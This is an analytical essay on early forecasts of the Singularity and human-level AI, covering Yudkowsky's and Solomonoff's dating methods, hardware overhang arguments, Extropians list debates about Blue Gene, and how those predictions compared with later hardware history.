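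Software can also determine which hardware is worth making. Yudkowsky concluded that manufacturers put one complicated processor on a chip instead of a thousand simple ones because programmers didn't know how to use a thousand. He hoped that Flare's self-optimizing compiler would rewrite existing programs to run on many processors at once, so Intel could sell such chips confident that customers' software would run well on them. Better software would then lead to better hardware sooner, although he did not rely on this because new chips take so long to develop.

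### More hardware, same date

Extra hardware can affect the Singularity without changing its date. Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that if software is the bottleneck, progress in hardware may make the Singularity more abrupt. According to Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, they found only a weak connection between better hardware and better AI in many fields. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Better software often seemed to bring bigger gains than better hardware.

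They did find ways in which hardware helps researchers discover better software, as Moravec had argued. Researchers can use faster computers to evolve new algorithms and work with larger datasets, and the spread of computers leads more talented people to study computer science. A faster chip can therefore save time even if existing computers are powerful enough to run the finished AI. Suppose the laboratory's researchers would spend four of their twenty years waiting for experiments to run. A computer four times as fast would cut this to one year, so the program would be ready in 2017.

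Much of the other work may be impossible to hurry. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that AI needs a chain of rare insights and experiments, each dependent on the ones before it. They thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten. If so, neither a faster chip nor a larger budget would make AI arrive much sooner, and computers would keep improving in the meantime.

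In the example where both parts are necessary, the laboratory can afford to run one human-level AI in 2012 but has no program until 2020. Computing power doubles four times in those eight years, so in 2020 the laboratory can immediately run sixteen copies for the same money. If computers had been four times as powerful from the start, it could run 64 copies, but still not before 2020. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". The laboratory could use it to run more copies, or faster or larger versions of the AI, any of which might speed up the next round of AI research.

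If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will probably need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They can then add copies only as fast as they can get more hardware. Shulman and Sandberg therefore expected an early Singularity to be gradual at first and a late one to be sharp, and thought it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth one. Clemmensen had described a similar limit in 1996. He expected his superhuman partnership to improve its software for a few hours, until it was using every computer on the internet as well as possible, and then to order more computers. Having more computers at the outset would have made this first burst larger but would not have made it start sooner.

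*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a more recent model, also distinguishes between having the software and being able to run it. In this model, developers can deploy a new capability only if the available infrastructure provides enough computing power. Infrastructure stays ahead of the software if it has an eightfold margin when the software reaches human level. If the margin is too small, the shortage of computing power can lengthen the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

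Shulman and Sandberg's explanation for a late Singularity partly undermines their reason for expecting a sharp one. If 10,000 human researchers can't speed up a chain of insights, 10,000 copies of an AI may not either. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, gave a stronger reason to expect rapid change: software can think faster on faster hardware, while a brain's speed is fixed. An AI that thinks sixteen times as fast can finish a chain of insights sooner, even working alone. It still has to wait for physical experiments, and sixteen times as many processors will not necessarily make one program sixteen times as fast.

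Better ways to divide up research might make the extra copies more useful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the "parallelization technology" that lets many workers share a project. One example is the AI company Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a project can make good use of more computing power at once. If such methods improve slowly, much of a hardware surplus could be wasted.

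If hardware can replace good software, programmers will use all the computing power they can afford to make up for weak methods. The first human-level AI will then be an inefficient program that fills the largest available computer, leaving little surplus computing power. But if the AI has to learn, it may need far more computing power to learn than to run afterwards. Its developers could then immediately run many copies on the machine they trained it on, even if hardware had been the bottleneck all along. In that case, an early Singularity would not necessarily be gradual.

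Sandberg concluded from the overhang that people who expect a late and sudden Singularity might want to slow Moore's law deliberately. If chip makers in the example stopped improving computers in 2012, AI would still arrive in 2020, but the laboratory could run only one copy instead of sixteen. Sandberg doubted that anyone would want to do this, or that most people would see the breakthrough coming. The alternatives were to speed up software research, which he thought very hard, or to work towards brain emulation, which might arrive while hardware was still the limit. If emulation stalled because neuroscientists didn't understand the brain well enough, computers would keep improving and the same overhang would build up.

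## What methods did early forecasters use to set and move their dates?

Forecasters could extend Moore's law to estimate when a computer of a given power would exist. To date AI itself, they also had to guess when someone would write the program, whether another technology would arrive first, and how much each piece of news should change the date. Yudkowsky left an unusually full record of how he made these guesses, because he kept explaining his dates to doubters on the Extropians list. Solomonoff had made the most mathematical attempt earlier, in a set of equations published in 1985.

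### Current Rate No Singularity

In an appendix to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to illustrate CRNS time, his baseline date at the present pace of progress. He started with a forecast of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995 from Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularized nanotechnology. Yudkowsky interpolated between various experts' guesses, adjusted for developments since 1995, and estimated even odds that nanotechnology would arrive by 2012. He put a 65 percent chance on the years 2007 to 2015 and a 95 percent chance on 2002 to 2020. After reports of technical breakthroughs and large new investments, he moved the date for even odds to 2010 or earlier.

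These ranges are narrow for a technology that nobody had built. A bell curve that roughly fits them would put the chance of nanotechnology arriving after 2025 at only one or two in a thousand.

He listed dates for other technologies too, and called them best guesses.

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
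| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that join a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| First contributions from people with brains modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading (transferring a human mind to a computer) | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

Yudkowsky set each technology's date on the assumption that none of the others would affect it, so the dates can't all be forecasts. His date for AI assumes that nobody has computers built with nanotechnology, yet the table puts nanotechnology ten years earlier. He wanted to know how far away each technology was at the time, so that he could see which would arrive first and how much he would have to speed up the others. If each date had allowed for all the other technologies, changing one would have meant recalculating them all.

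The table doesn't directly give a date for the Singularity. Suppose two independent technologies could each produce superhuman intelligence, and each has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2020. There is a 75 percent chance that at least one arrives by then, so the Singularity would probably come earlier than the date for either technology alone.

Two technologies expected at the same date can also differ in how easily someone could hasten them. In September 1999 Bryan Moss told the Extropians that software was as far from AI as ordinary desktop machines were from quantum computers. Yudkowsky agreed about the distance and put both AI and desktop quantum computers at 2020. But he pointed out that hastening quantum computing required a big, expensive laboratory, while hastening AI required only a desktop computer, a compiler and an excellent mind. He applied the same reasoning to the race with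 nanotechnology. AI had to gain ten years to match it, which he thought plausible. Uploading had to gain thirty years and was much harder to accelerate, so he thought that race was basically impossible to win. He gave no figures for ease of acceleration, although his conclusion depends on it as much as on the dates.

When another member asked where the 2020 figure came from, Yudkowsky joked that AI researchers would need that long to "think their way out of a cardboard box" if he wasn't running things. He would have liked to finish by 2005. His answer clarifies the definition of the baseline, which excludes whatever the forecaster himself hopes to do.

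CRNS time is in principle a good way to measure the causal shift from a new chip. But Yudkowsky kept updating the baseline as news came in, and he did not separate news that changed the pace of progress from news that corrected his view of it. Large investments could bring nanotechnology forward, while a reported breakthrough might only show that laboratories were further along than he had realized. His dates for other technologies were also rounded to multiples of five or ten years, too coarse to show the effect of most new chips, and he admitted that he did not explain where he got them.

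### Navigation

Yudkowsky used CRNS time as one tool in a larger method he called "navigation", the skill of choosing between futures. He complained that futurists usually presented a single future and tried to predict it. A navigator asks how each action changes the probability of each possible future, multiplies each probability by the value of that future, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total.

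In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30 percent chance of leading to a war fought with nanotechnology and a 50 percent chance of leading to the Singularity. A second action lowers these chances to 20 and 45 percent. He didn't finish the calculation. If the Singularity is worth 1, the war −L, and every other future 0, then the first action is worth 0.50 − 0.30L and the second 0.45 − 0.20L. A navigator should therefore accept the second action's lower chance of a Singularity if L is more than one-half, that is, if the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good.

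This sum depends on how far the probabilities move, so a small change in a large risk can matter more than a large change in a trivial one. Yudkowsky applied this to people who preferred a Singularity through uploading and might be tempted to sabotage AI. He thought this infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and war more likely, so it would be a mistake even if uploaded humans were somewhat nicer than AIs.

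Under navigation, a faster chip matters for how it changes the odds that AI arrives before nanotechnology, rather than for how many years it saves. Yudkowsky's first estimate gave nanotechnology a 65 percent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, or about 8 percentage points per year. A chip that moved AI from 2012 to 2010 would therefore raise the chance that AI comes first by about 16 percentage points. A chip that moved AI from 2032 to 2030 would also save two years, but it would hardly change the odds, since nanotechnology would almost certainly have arrived long before. And if the chip helped the designers of nanotechnology as much as the AI programmers, it might bring both dates forward and leave the order the same.

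Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used the arithmetic. He thought that getting the relative quantities right to within an order of magnitude was enough, and that navigation was the wrong skill for a decision if the advice still depended on small changes in the assumptions. By that rule, navigation seldom works for a single chip, because the chip is worth 16 percentage points if hardware is limiting AI and perhaps nothing if software is. Nobody could say with confidence which was the limit.

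### Probability curves

By October 2001 members of the list were sorting themselves by their expected dates. Clemmensen said he still expected the Singularity in 2006 and Yudkowsky seemed to favor 2008. He put most mainstream projections between 2020 and 2050, with newer ones closer to 2015 or 2020. Yudkowsky answered that he expressed his estimated time to Singularity, or ETS, as a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5 percent at 2005 and 2020.

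"Below 5 percent at 2020" could mean a less than 5 percent chance that the Singularity would come in that year, or a less than 5 percent chance that it would come later. Yudkowsky's message the next day suggests the second meaning, because he wrote that 2005 to 2020 covered nine-tenths of the probability, which leaves a tenth for earlier and later dates combined.

A probability curve is more informative than a single year, since two people who both answer "2009" may disagree completely about 2020. But a forecaster can quote the early end of the same curve to a donor, the peak to a friend and the late end to a critic, and each listener will think he has heard the forecast.

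Yudkowsky attached two conditions to his curve. The first was that world events went on more or less as usual, without a nuclear war or a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. The second was that a Singularity Institute existed. For a world without an organized drive for the Singularity, he stretched the nine-tenths range to 2005–2025. He was therefore making a causal claim, that an organized effort could take five years off the late end of the range, but he did not say how far it moved the peak.

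Yudkowsky had made another conditional forecast in October 1997. He expected several years to pass before "Big Money" went into developing the Singularity. He gave two-to-one odds that either the Singularity or the destruction of the world would follow within two years of that investment. On this view, a large investor would matter far more than a new processor, but he offered no evidence for the odds or the two-year period.

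Several people on the list suspected that forecasters' dates reflected temperament rather than evidence. One wondered whether young people expected faster change than people who had been adults for decades. Clemmensen, who expected the Singularity sooner than Yudkowsky did, replied that he was in his fifties. Leitl joked that forecasters who chose 2040 or 2050 could avoid looking foolish by escaping into an old people's home or a cryonics company's insulated flask for the frozen dead. Yudkowsky took this seriously, and thought fear of embarrassment led people to plan for 2040 when nearly all the probability lay before 2020. He called a Singularity in 2050 "absurd", barring a catastrophe that destroyed technology, and said he was putting himself to a public test.

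### Extrapolating the forecasts themselves

Yudkowsky first arrived at 2008 by what he called his "oddest calculating method yet". In a message of 5 October 1997, he estimated that the expected date of the Singularity had been 2035 in 1980 and 2020 in 1995, so it had moved one year earlier with each passing year. He extended this trend to the point where the expected date would be the current year.

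In year t, the forecast date is 2035 − (t − 1980), or 4015 − t, which equals t in mid-2007 (t = 2007.5). Yudkowsky gave 2008. In general, if the forecast date is g years away and moves s years earlier each year, it arrives in g/(1 + s) years. In 1995 the date was 25 years away and s was 1, which gives 12.5 years.

He found the argument "strangely compelling", perhaps because it sounded "so meta", and its basic idea is reasonable. If forecasters notice that news always moves their dates in the same direction, they have been repeating a mistake and should correct the rest of it immediately instead of waiting for more news. But two points are weak evidence of a trend.

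Finney doubted the first point and wanted evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted the Singularity for 2035, 55 years ahead. He didn't think anyone knew of the idea then. Yudkowsky, replying from memory, thought that Moravec had made the first calculation for human-equivalent AI in "1980 or thereabouts", or possibly 1984, and that the answer was 2035. Finney then turned to *Mind Children*, published in 1988, which gave dates of 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer, 22 and 42 years ahead.

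The result depends heavily on which forecast starts the series. If Moravec made his 2035 forecast in 1984, the date moved fifteen years earlier in eleven years, and the lines meet in 2005. They also meet in 2005 if the series starts from the personal computer forecast in *Mind Children*. If it starts from the supercomputer forecast, the expected date moved later, from 2010 in 1988 to 2020 in 1995, and the lines never meet. Finney also mentioned "Bookworm, Run!", a story Vinge published in 1966 that, according to its later notes, set intelligence enhancement in 1984. Starting from that story, the date had been moving later for thirty years.

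Finney thought the Singularity "stays about 20-30 years in the future", as AI had since the 1950s. In the formula, this makes s equal to −1 and the wait infinite. He thought this happened because people can guess what technology will do over the next ten years but have little idea what will happen after twenty, so they safely predict wonders for twenty to thirty years away. A forecast made this way would contain almost no information about AI, and its date would move later every year even if nothing had delayed the Singularity.

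Moravec's dates fit neither rule well. The 2030 date in *Mind Children* was further away than Finney's thirty years, and Moravec's estimate for cheap human-level hardware stayed near 2030 for years afterwards, so it neither moved a year earlier each year nor stayed a fixed number of years away. Clemmensen's date did not move. By his own account, he predicted in May 1996 that the Singularity would come within a decade, and in 2001 he was still saying 2006.

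Finney also gave a warning from forecasts of travel speed. In 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine extrapolated the record of how fast people had travelled and found that human speed would become infinite in 1982. Gregory Sullivan, who had first told the list about Stine's curve, agreed that it starkly illustrated simplistic extrapolation. Michael Lorrey objected that space travel's speed record was a poor guide to what was possible, because it had depended on public policy and military strategy. If anything, this objection counts against Yudkowsky's method, because a series of forecasts depends on opinion as well as on technology.

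Lorrey thought 2008 was "not so far off" for the first steps, because Moravec had expected a sufficiently powerful supercomputer before 2010. The two methods gave nearly the same year, but this doesn't support the extrapolation, because Moravec's figure was for a large computer with no program, and a trend that starts from that figure points the wrong way. Brian Atkins, another member, agreed with Finney about software and thought it might get slower and slower unless programmers found ways to reduce its complexity. He was confident about hardware for twenty years, and asked whether enough of it would make it possible to program an AI.

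### Solomonoff's equations

Twelve years earlier, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) had tried to derive a date from a model of what drives progress. He divided AI's development into milestones, the first of which, Milestone A, was the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting.

- Milestone B is a general theory of problem solving, including the kind that people call creative.
- Milestone C is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
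- Milestone D is a machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns in a usable form.
- Milestone E is a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields for which people designed it.
- Milestone F is a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- Milestone G is a machine with many times that capacity.

Solomonoff considered the general theory, Milestone B, the most critical bottleneck. He thought it might take one to fifty years, and more probably two to twenty-five. Milestones C and D might follow in as little as five or ten years, and E a few years after that. He complained that too few people were working on theory because the commercial success of expert systems had drawn bright graduate students into industry. Expert systems are programs that apply many stored facts about one field. If he was right, their success delayed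 AI.

The mathematics begins once machines can do computer science. Solomonoff assumed a human community of several thousand creative people, and about ten thousand human-level machines to equal it. Let c be the size of the community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. His two equations are:

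**dc/dt = Rx**

**d(ln x)/dt = Ac**

The first equation describes how quickly spending adds machines to the community. In the second, the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when the community's size is constant, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. When machines have doubled the size of the community, the doubling time falls to two years. Cheaper computing lets people buy more machines, which lowers the price further.

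Combining the equations gives:

**dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R**

Once c is large, its growth rate is roughly proportional to its square, so it reaches infinity at a finite time. Solomonoff calculated this time as 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. (Solving the equation again gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) He didn't believe c would actually become infinite. He wrote that such results in science usually mean that the equations break down near that point. But he thought c was very likely to grow by a factor of at least 100 in the eleven years calculated for R = 0.1, which would be enough for Milestone G.

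To set a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1, so the infinity point would come about eleven years later, around 2036.

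His model can also be used to estimate the effect of a faster chip, although he did not use it for this. Suppose an invention in 1985 had suddenly cut the price of computing to a tenth, and that the price had then kept halving every four years. The community of machines would have become affordable about thirteen years sooner, in 2012, and the rest of the schedule would have moved with it, provided someone had found the general theory in time. If the same invention came in 2025 instead, it would act like a tenfold increase in spending and shorten the remaining eleven years to between four and five. The gain would be only six and a half years, because machines would already be speeding up their own development and there would be less time left to cut.

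Solomonoff's forecast depends mostly on the second equation. He noted that computing had become steadily cheaper only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He could see technologies that would continue the trend for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond these he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He didn't test the assumption that a larger community makes computing cheaper in proportion. Hanson later remarked that hardware had not doubled faster as the number of researchers grew, which is evidence against that assumption.

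In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of a brain-equivalent machine by a factor of three to ten. Given the halving time he assumed, that would delay the schedule by six to thirteen years. He also thought he might have overestimated, by at least the same factor, the machinery needed to match the community. This is because scientists can share their ideas only through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to everything in the other parts. The two corrections would move the date in opposite directions, so he left it unchanged.

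Solomonoff worked out a feedback loop similar to Yudkowsky's half-serious series of shrinking doublings more than a decade earlier, and included costs and a starting point, but his machines only grow in number and do not get smarter. Yudkowsky announced his own later study of the subject in *New report*, where he agreed with Sandberg that people had written formulas for sharp speedups in growth but had barely tried to treat Good's intelligence explosion formally.

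### Why Yudkowsky moved his date to 2008

Jim Fehlinger remembered Yudkowsky moving his date for the Singularity from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In January 2001, he asked on the Extropians list whether the new date depended on a software breakthrough on slightly better computers or a major change in hardware. He guessed it was software, though he hoped it was hardware. Yudkowsky replied with four reasons and said his range still extended to 2020.

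His main reason was that he believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race connecting its computers to build one, after a long accumulation of programming skill. If his design would have worked, finding it was a causal shift, because it would have brought AI sooner. If the design was wrong, only his opinion changed, and a forecaster can't tell which of these has happened from how confident he feels.

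Yudkowsky's second reason was that neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second. He argued that the brain therefore needs enormous numbers of them mainly to get through naturally sequential work. A spreadsheet would also need massively parallel hardware if each processor ran at 200 cycles a second. A fast computer would not need most of that parallel hardware, so he cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude.

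By the formula for a faster chip, d × log₂(k), such a cut brings the date forward 15 years if the factor is 1,000 and 20 years if it is 10,000, assuming an 18-month doubling time. Yudkowsky did not do this calculation, but it could account for his whole move from 2025 to 2008. The cut is purely a revised estimate. His argument changed nothing about brains or computers, so if he was right, the Singularity had been closer all along.

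The argument is doubtful for much of what the brain does. In Moravec's account, the retina examines a million patches of an image at once, and a fast processor that takes the patches one at a time still has to examine all of them. The saving applies only where the brain uses many neurons to make up for their slowness, and Yudkowsky did not say in his message how he had measured this. It is also unclear why a lower hardware requirement should have moved his date so far, since he had already claimed in 1998 that humanity had enough hardware.

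Yudkowsky's third reason was that nanotechnology had advanced far faster than he expected and, to a lesser extent, so had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the idea of the Singularity. This reason mixes the two kinds of change. New money and new supporters could hasten the work, but "faster than expected" compares events with his earlier belief, and the laboratories may simply have been further along than he had thought.

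Last, Yudkowsky had changed the question. He used to ask how ridiculous it was to imagine that he would ever collect Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he would have to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. Someone who wonders about a pension wants a late date that is safe to rely on, while someone with plans to finish wants an early one. He could therefore have moved from a late date to an early one without new evidence or any change in his probabilities.

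Of the four reasons, the revised brain estimate and the change of question could not have affected when the Singularity would happen, but the other two might have. None of the four was a named chip or a programming language, although the institute launched the Flare language six months later.

### Years gained from a named machine

Searches of the mailing-list archives have turned up no message in which anyone worked out by how many years a named chip or programming language would delay or hasten the Singularity, although the formula for a faster chip is easy to apply. The archives are large, so such a message may exist.

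Clark (1999), in *Blue Gene*, compared IBM's schedule with Moore's law. IBM had announced that it would spend $100 million to build a machine 500 times as fast as the two fastest supercomputers in the world. Clark wrote that this should take 15 years by Moore's law, but that IBM was promising it in five.

A factor of 500 is about nine doublings, so Clark was assuming one doubling every 20 months. The machine would be ten years ahead of that trend. At one doubling every 12 months, which Moravec saw in the late 1990s, it would be only four years ahead. Some of the lead would come from the size of the budget rather than better technology.

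Clark did not say when AI would arrive, and a ten-year lead in hardware would not have brought AI forward by ten years. IBM intended Blue Gene for one problem, how proteins fold, and planned to give it more than a million simple processors, which most programmers would not have known how to use. Clark thought it might also help to design nanomachines. Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, so that use could have made the machine unwelcome to him.

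In February 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *computing breakthrough*, forwarded another announcement, a press release from the Salt Lake City company Star Bridge Systems about a supercomputer nicknamed Hal. It was about the size of a desktop computer and used 280 chips whose circuits its software could rearrange as it ran. The software, Viva, was both a new programming language and an operating system. The company claimed that Hal could perform 12.8 trillion operations a second and cost $26 million, compared with a sustained 1.2 trillion for IBM's $94 million Blue Pacific.

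At face value, Hal delivered nearly forty times as much computing per dollar, equal to about eight years of progress at an 18-month doubling time. Yudkowsky attached no new date to the announcement. Half an hour later he forwarded a reader's criticism from the technology site Slashdot. Hal had reached its top speed by adding 4-bit numbers, which range only from 0 to 15. On 16-bit numbers it performed 3.8 trillion operations a second, which reduces the eight years to about five. Even five years is too high an estimate, because IBM had timed its machine on real nuclear-weapons programs, while Hal's additions barely used its memory.

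## How well did the early judgements hold up?

IBM announced Blue Gene on 6 December 1999, and members of the Extropians list argued the same day about what it meant for AI. Their views are unusually easy to check because they gave numbers and the machine had a due date.

### Blue Gene and the size of the brain

The Reuters story that Clark posted the next day gave the machine's planned speed as 10¹⁵ operations a second. Dan Hook noted that this was a hundred times too slow to match the brain, whose computing power was commonly estimated at 10¹⁷. He thought software was the bigger problem: "the hardware is willing, but the software is weak". He found the machine's intended use, protein folding, disturbingly close to designing nanomachines. He thought a seed AI was increasingly unlikely to arrive before military nanotechnology, and suggested that people design a way to evacuate the Earth.

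Robert Bradbury replied that Moravec's estimate for the brain was only 10¹⁴. He also estimated 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations a second for the neocortex, which he thought largely accounts for the difference between human and animal intelligence. He based this on its having about 20 billion neurons, each firing 10 to 100 times a second.

| Operations per second needed | Blue Gene's planned speed, compared with the need | When a supercomputer reached that speed |
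|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ (Hook) | One-hundredth | 2018 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec's figure) | 10 times | 2005 |
| 10¹¹ to 10¹² (Bradbury, neocortex only) | 1,000 to 10,000 times | By 1997 |

Depending on the estimate, the same machine was either far too slow or far more than enough. The estimates differ mostly because they count signals differently. Bradbury counted one operation each time a neuron fires, while Bostrom's upper bound, also 10¹⁷, counts thousands because the signal reaches thousands of synapses. Bradbury's only supporting evidence was that computers could recognize speech with well under a billion operations a second.

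If Bradbury's neocortex figure was right, the fastest computer of 1997 already had enough power, and Blue Gene's speed could not hasten AI. He still told AI researchers to be excited, because he thought they needed a better architecture. They already had neural-network software, he wrote, but existing computers moved data between processors too slowly. He called this "the *real* bottleneck" and expected Blue Gene to relieve it by putting processors and memory on the same chip. He predicted "brains on a desk" between 2007 and 2015. At $500 each, the roughly 32,000 chips would cost $16 million. If the price per chip fell to that of ordinary memory, they would cost $819,000, and after two further tenfold cuts about $8,000. Leitl objected that Blue Gene's design gives each processor too little memory for large data structures.

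Bradbury was right that neural networks needed parallel chips, as their success on GPUs later showed. By 2008, near the start of his forecast range, a single video card could perform about 10¹² operations a second, enough to meet his figure for the neocortex. But nobody had a desktop computer equivalent to a human brain.

Yudkowsky was less pessimistic than Hook. He wrote that with enough luck, 2005 "could see the debut of reasonably good AI", perhaps good enough for a seed AI if it had massive computing power. He had given up on running one across the Internet and hoped to rent Blue Gene or something like it. He concluded that "both versions of the apocalypse remain on schedule", so the announcement had not changed his dates.

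That evening Yudkowsky added that any half-decent seed AI should be able to adapt itself to Blue Gene's unusual processors. He was more worried that programmers might need the hardware to get the seed AI to the point where it could rewrite its own code, or even to develop its design. This was the most perceptive remark in the thread, because neural-network researchers did need fast parallel hardware to find out which of their designs worked.

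Bradbury offered to help negotiate time on a cluster of ordinary computers "if you've got software to run on it". Yudkowsky had no seed AI to run, and the *Plan* he announced less than four weeks later was still a proposal for how to begin.

### When the machine arrived

A forecaster could have noticed that IBM had not promised a finished product, because *Simplicity makes for superfast computing* (Peterson, 1999) called the project a "5-year exploratory research initiative". IBM kept to its target date for some time, and *IBM gears up to gene challenge* (Crease, 2003) still gave 2005. In late 2005, Blue Gene/L at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory performed about 280 trillion operations a second on the standard supercomputer benchmark, little more than a quarter of the original goal of 10¹⁵. In 2008, Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos, became the first general-purpose machine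 to pass 10¹⁵ on that benchmark. Some of its processors were a version of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3.

Reaching 10¹⁵ from Bostrom's starting point of 1.5 × 10¹² in December 1997 takes 9.4 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would happen in spring 2007, and at one every 18 months, in early 2012. IBM's target of the end of 2004 was therefore between two and seven years ahead of the trend, depending on the doubling time. Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ a year later than the faster trend and more than three years earlier than the slower one, which gives an actual doubling time of about 13 months.

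The 500-fold gain that Clark expected to take 15 years took eight and a half. He had assumed a rate of improvement closer to that of individual chips, but supercomputers improved faster because buyers also paid for more processors. A forecaster who ignored IBM's announcement and assumed a doubling every year would have missed the real date by about a year.

Bostrom's own hardware dates did very well. The benchmark records put 10¹⁴ at 2005 and 10¹⁷ at 2018, both inside his ranges.

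Comparing such speed with a brain's is harder. According to a news story reposted on TechPowerUp, researchers used Blue Gene/L to run a simulation as complex as half a mouse's brain, and were still trying to make it run faster. By Moravec's estimate, the full Livermore machine had more computing power than a human brain. But his estimate covers only the useful work that neurons do, and a simulation also has to reproduce how they do it.

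### The dates that have passed

Superhuman AI did not arrive in 2005 (Yudkowsky's preferred finish date), 2006 (Clemmensen's date) or 2008 (the start of the period Yudkowsky thought most likely). The *Plan*'s 2010 was only a deadline, but the nanotechnology forecast behind it failed. By 2020, the end of Yudkowsky's 95 percent range, nobody had built the molecular factories he had in mind.

His probability curve of 2001 also missed, even though both of his conditions held. He had put 90 percent of the probability between 2005 and 2020, and the Singularity did not come in those years. The two forecasts were not independent, since someone who overestimates the speed of technology in general will tend to miss both. If they had been independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have missed both only once in 200 times, because he would miss a 90 percent range one time in ten and a 95 percent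 range one time in twenty.

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was wider and remains open, as does Moravec's date of 2040 for a robot with human intellectual abilities.

Yudkowsky first arrived at 2008 by extrapolating other people's forecasts, and a recent survey gives a second test of that method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The date was then 24 years away and moving 13 years earlier per year, so by Yudkowsky's method the machines should have arrived after 24/(1 + 13) years, or in 2025, but they didn't. The method treats a change in forecasts as a steady trend, but a sudden change of opinion can move a survey by a decade.

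### Finney's hardware wall

In the same exchange of October 1997, Finney predicted that computing would "hit a big wall" within ten years. He argued that engineers could not keep shrinking the features on silicon chips because the material sets a minimum voltage. The same voltage over a shorter distance produces a stronger electric field, which would cause problems. He saw no practical replacement for silicon. Yudkowsky answered "Yawn" and listed possible ways around the wall, including copper circuits, parallel processing, quantum transistors, nanotechnology and diamond disk drives.

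Finney was right about the voltage. A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance of its transistors, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Shrinking a transistor to 0.7 of its former length and width lets twice as many fit on a chip and reduces each one's capacitance to about 0.7 of its former value. If the voltage also falls to 0.7 of its former value, the clock can run 1.4 times as fast while each transistor uses half as much power, so the chip gets no hotter. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before at that clock speed, so the chip uses twice as much.

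By the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors leaked too much current when switched off. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from about 300 million cycles a second in 1997 to 3.8 billion in 2004. Clock speeds then hit a wall, within Finney's ten years, and hardly rose over the next decade. At the old rate they would have passed 100 billion cycles a second.

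But Yudkowsky was wrong that it would stop chips from shrinking. Intel's desktop processors had 7.5 million transistors in 1997 and more than fifty times as many in 2007, and were still made of silicon. From 2005, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Of the solutions he listed, copper wiring and parallel processing helped, but the exotic ones did not.

How much the wall affected AI depended on the program. If a tenth of a program's work has to happen in sequence, extra processors can never make it more than ten times as fast. Neural networks can divide nearly all their work among processors, so they kept gaining from new chips long after most ordinary programs had stopped. This also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that a fast sequential computer could do without most of the brain's parallel hardware. He may be right in principle, but the systems that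 succeeded relied on enormous numbers of parallel calculations.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

A few forecasts from one mailing list are a small sample. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, collected by two researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year by taking the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer in a survey.

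The predicted dates differed so much that they could not all be good forecasts. Even the people Armstrong and Sotala classed as experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predictions put AI within five years of that date.

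Armstrong and Sotala found more support for Finney's suspicion that AI always stays a few decades away. Of 62 predictions by supposed experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 by supposed non-experts. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, which they took as a sign that current forecasters were repeating old mistakes. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because by 2012 a forecast from 1990 could have failed only if it put AI less than 22 years ahead, so a collection of failed forecasts leaves out many of the long ones.

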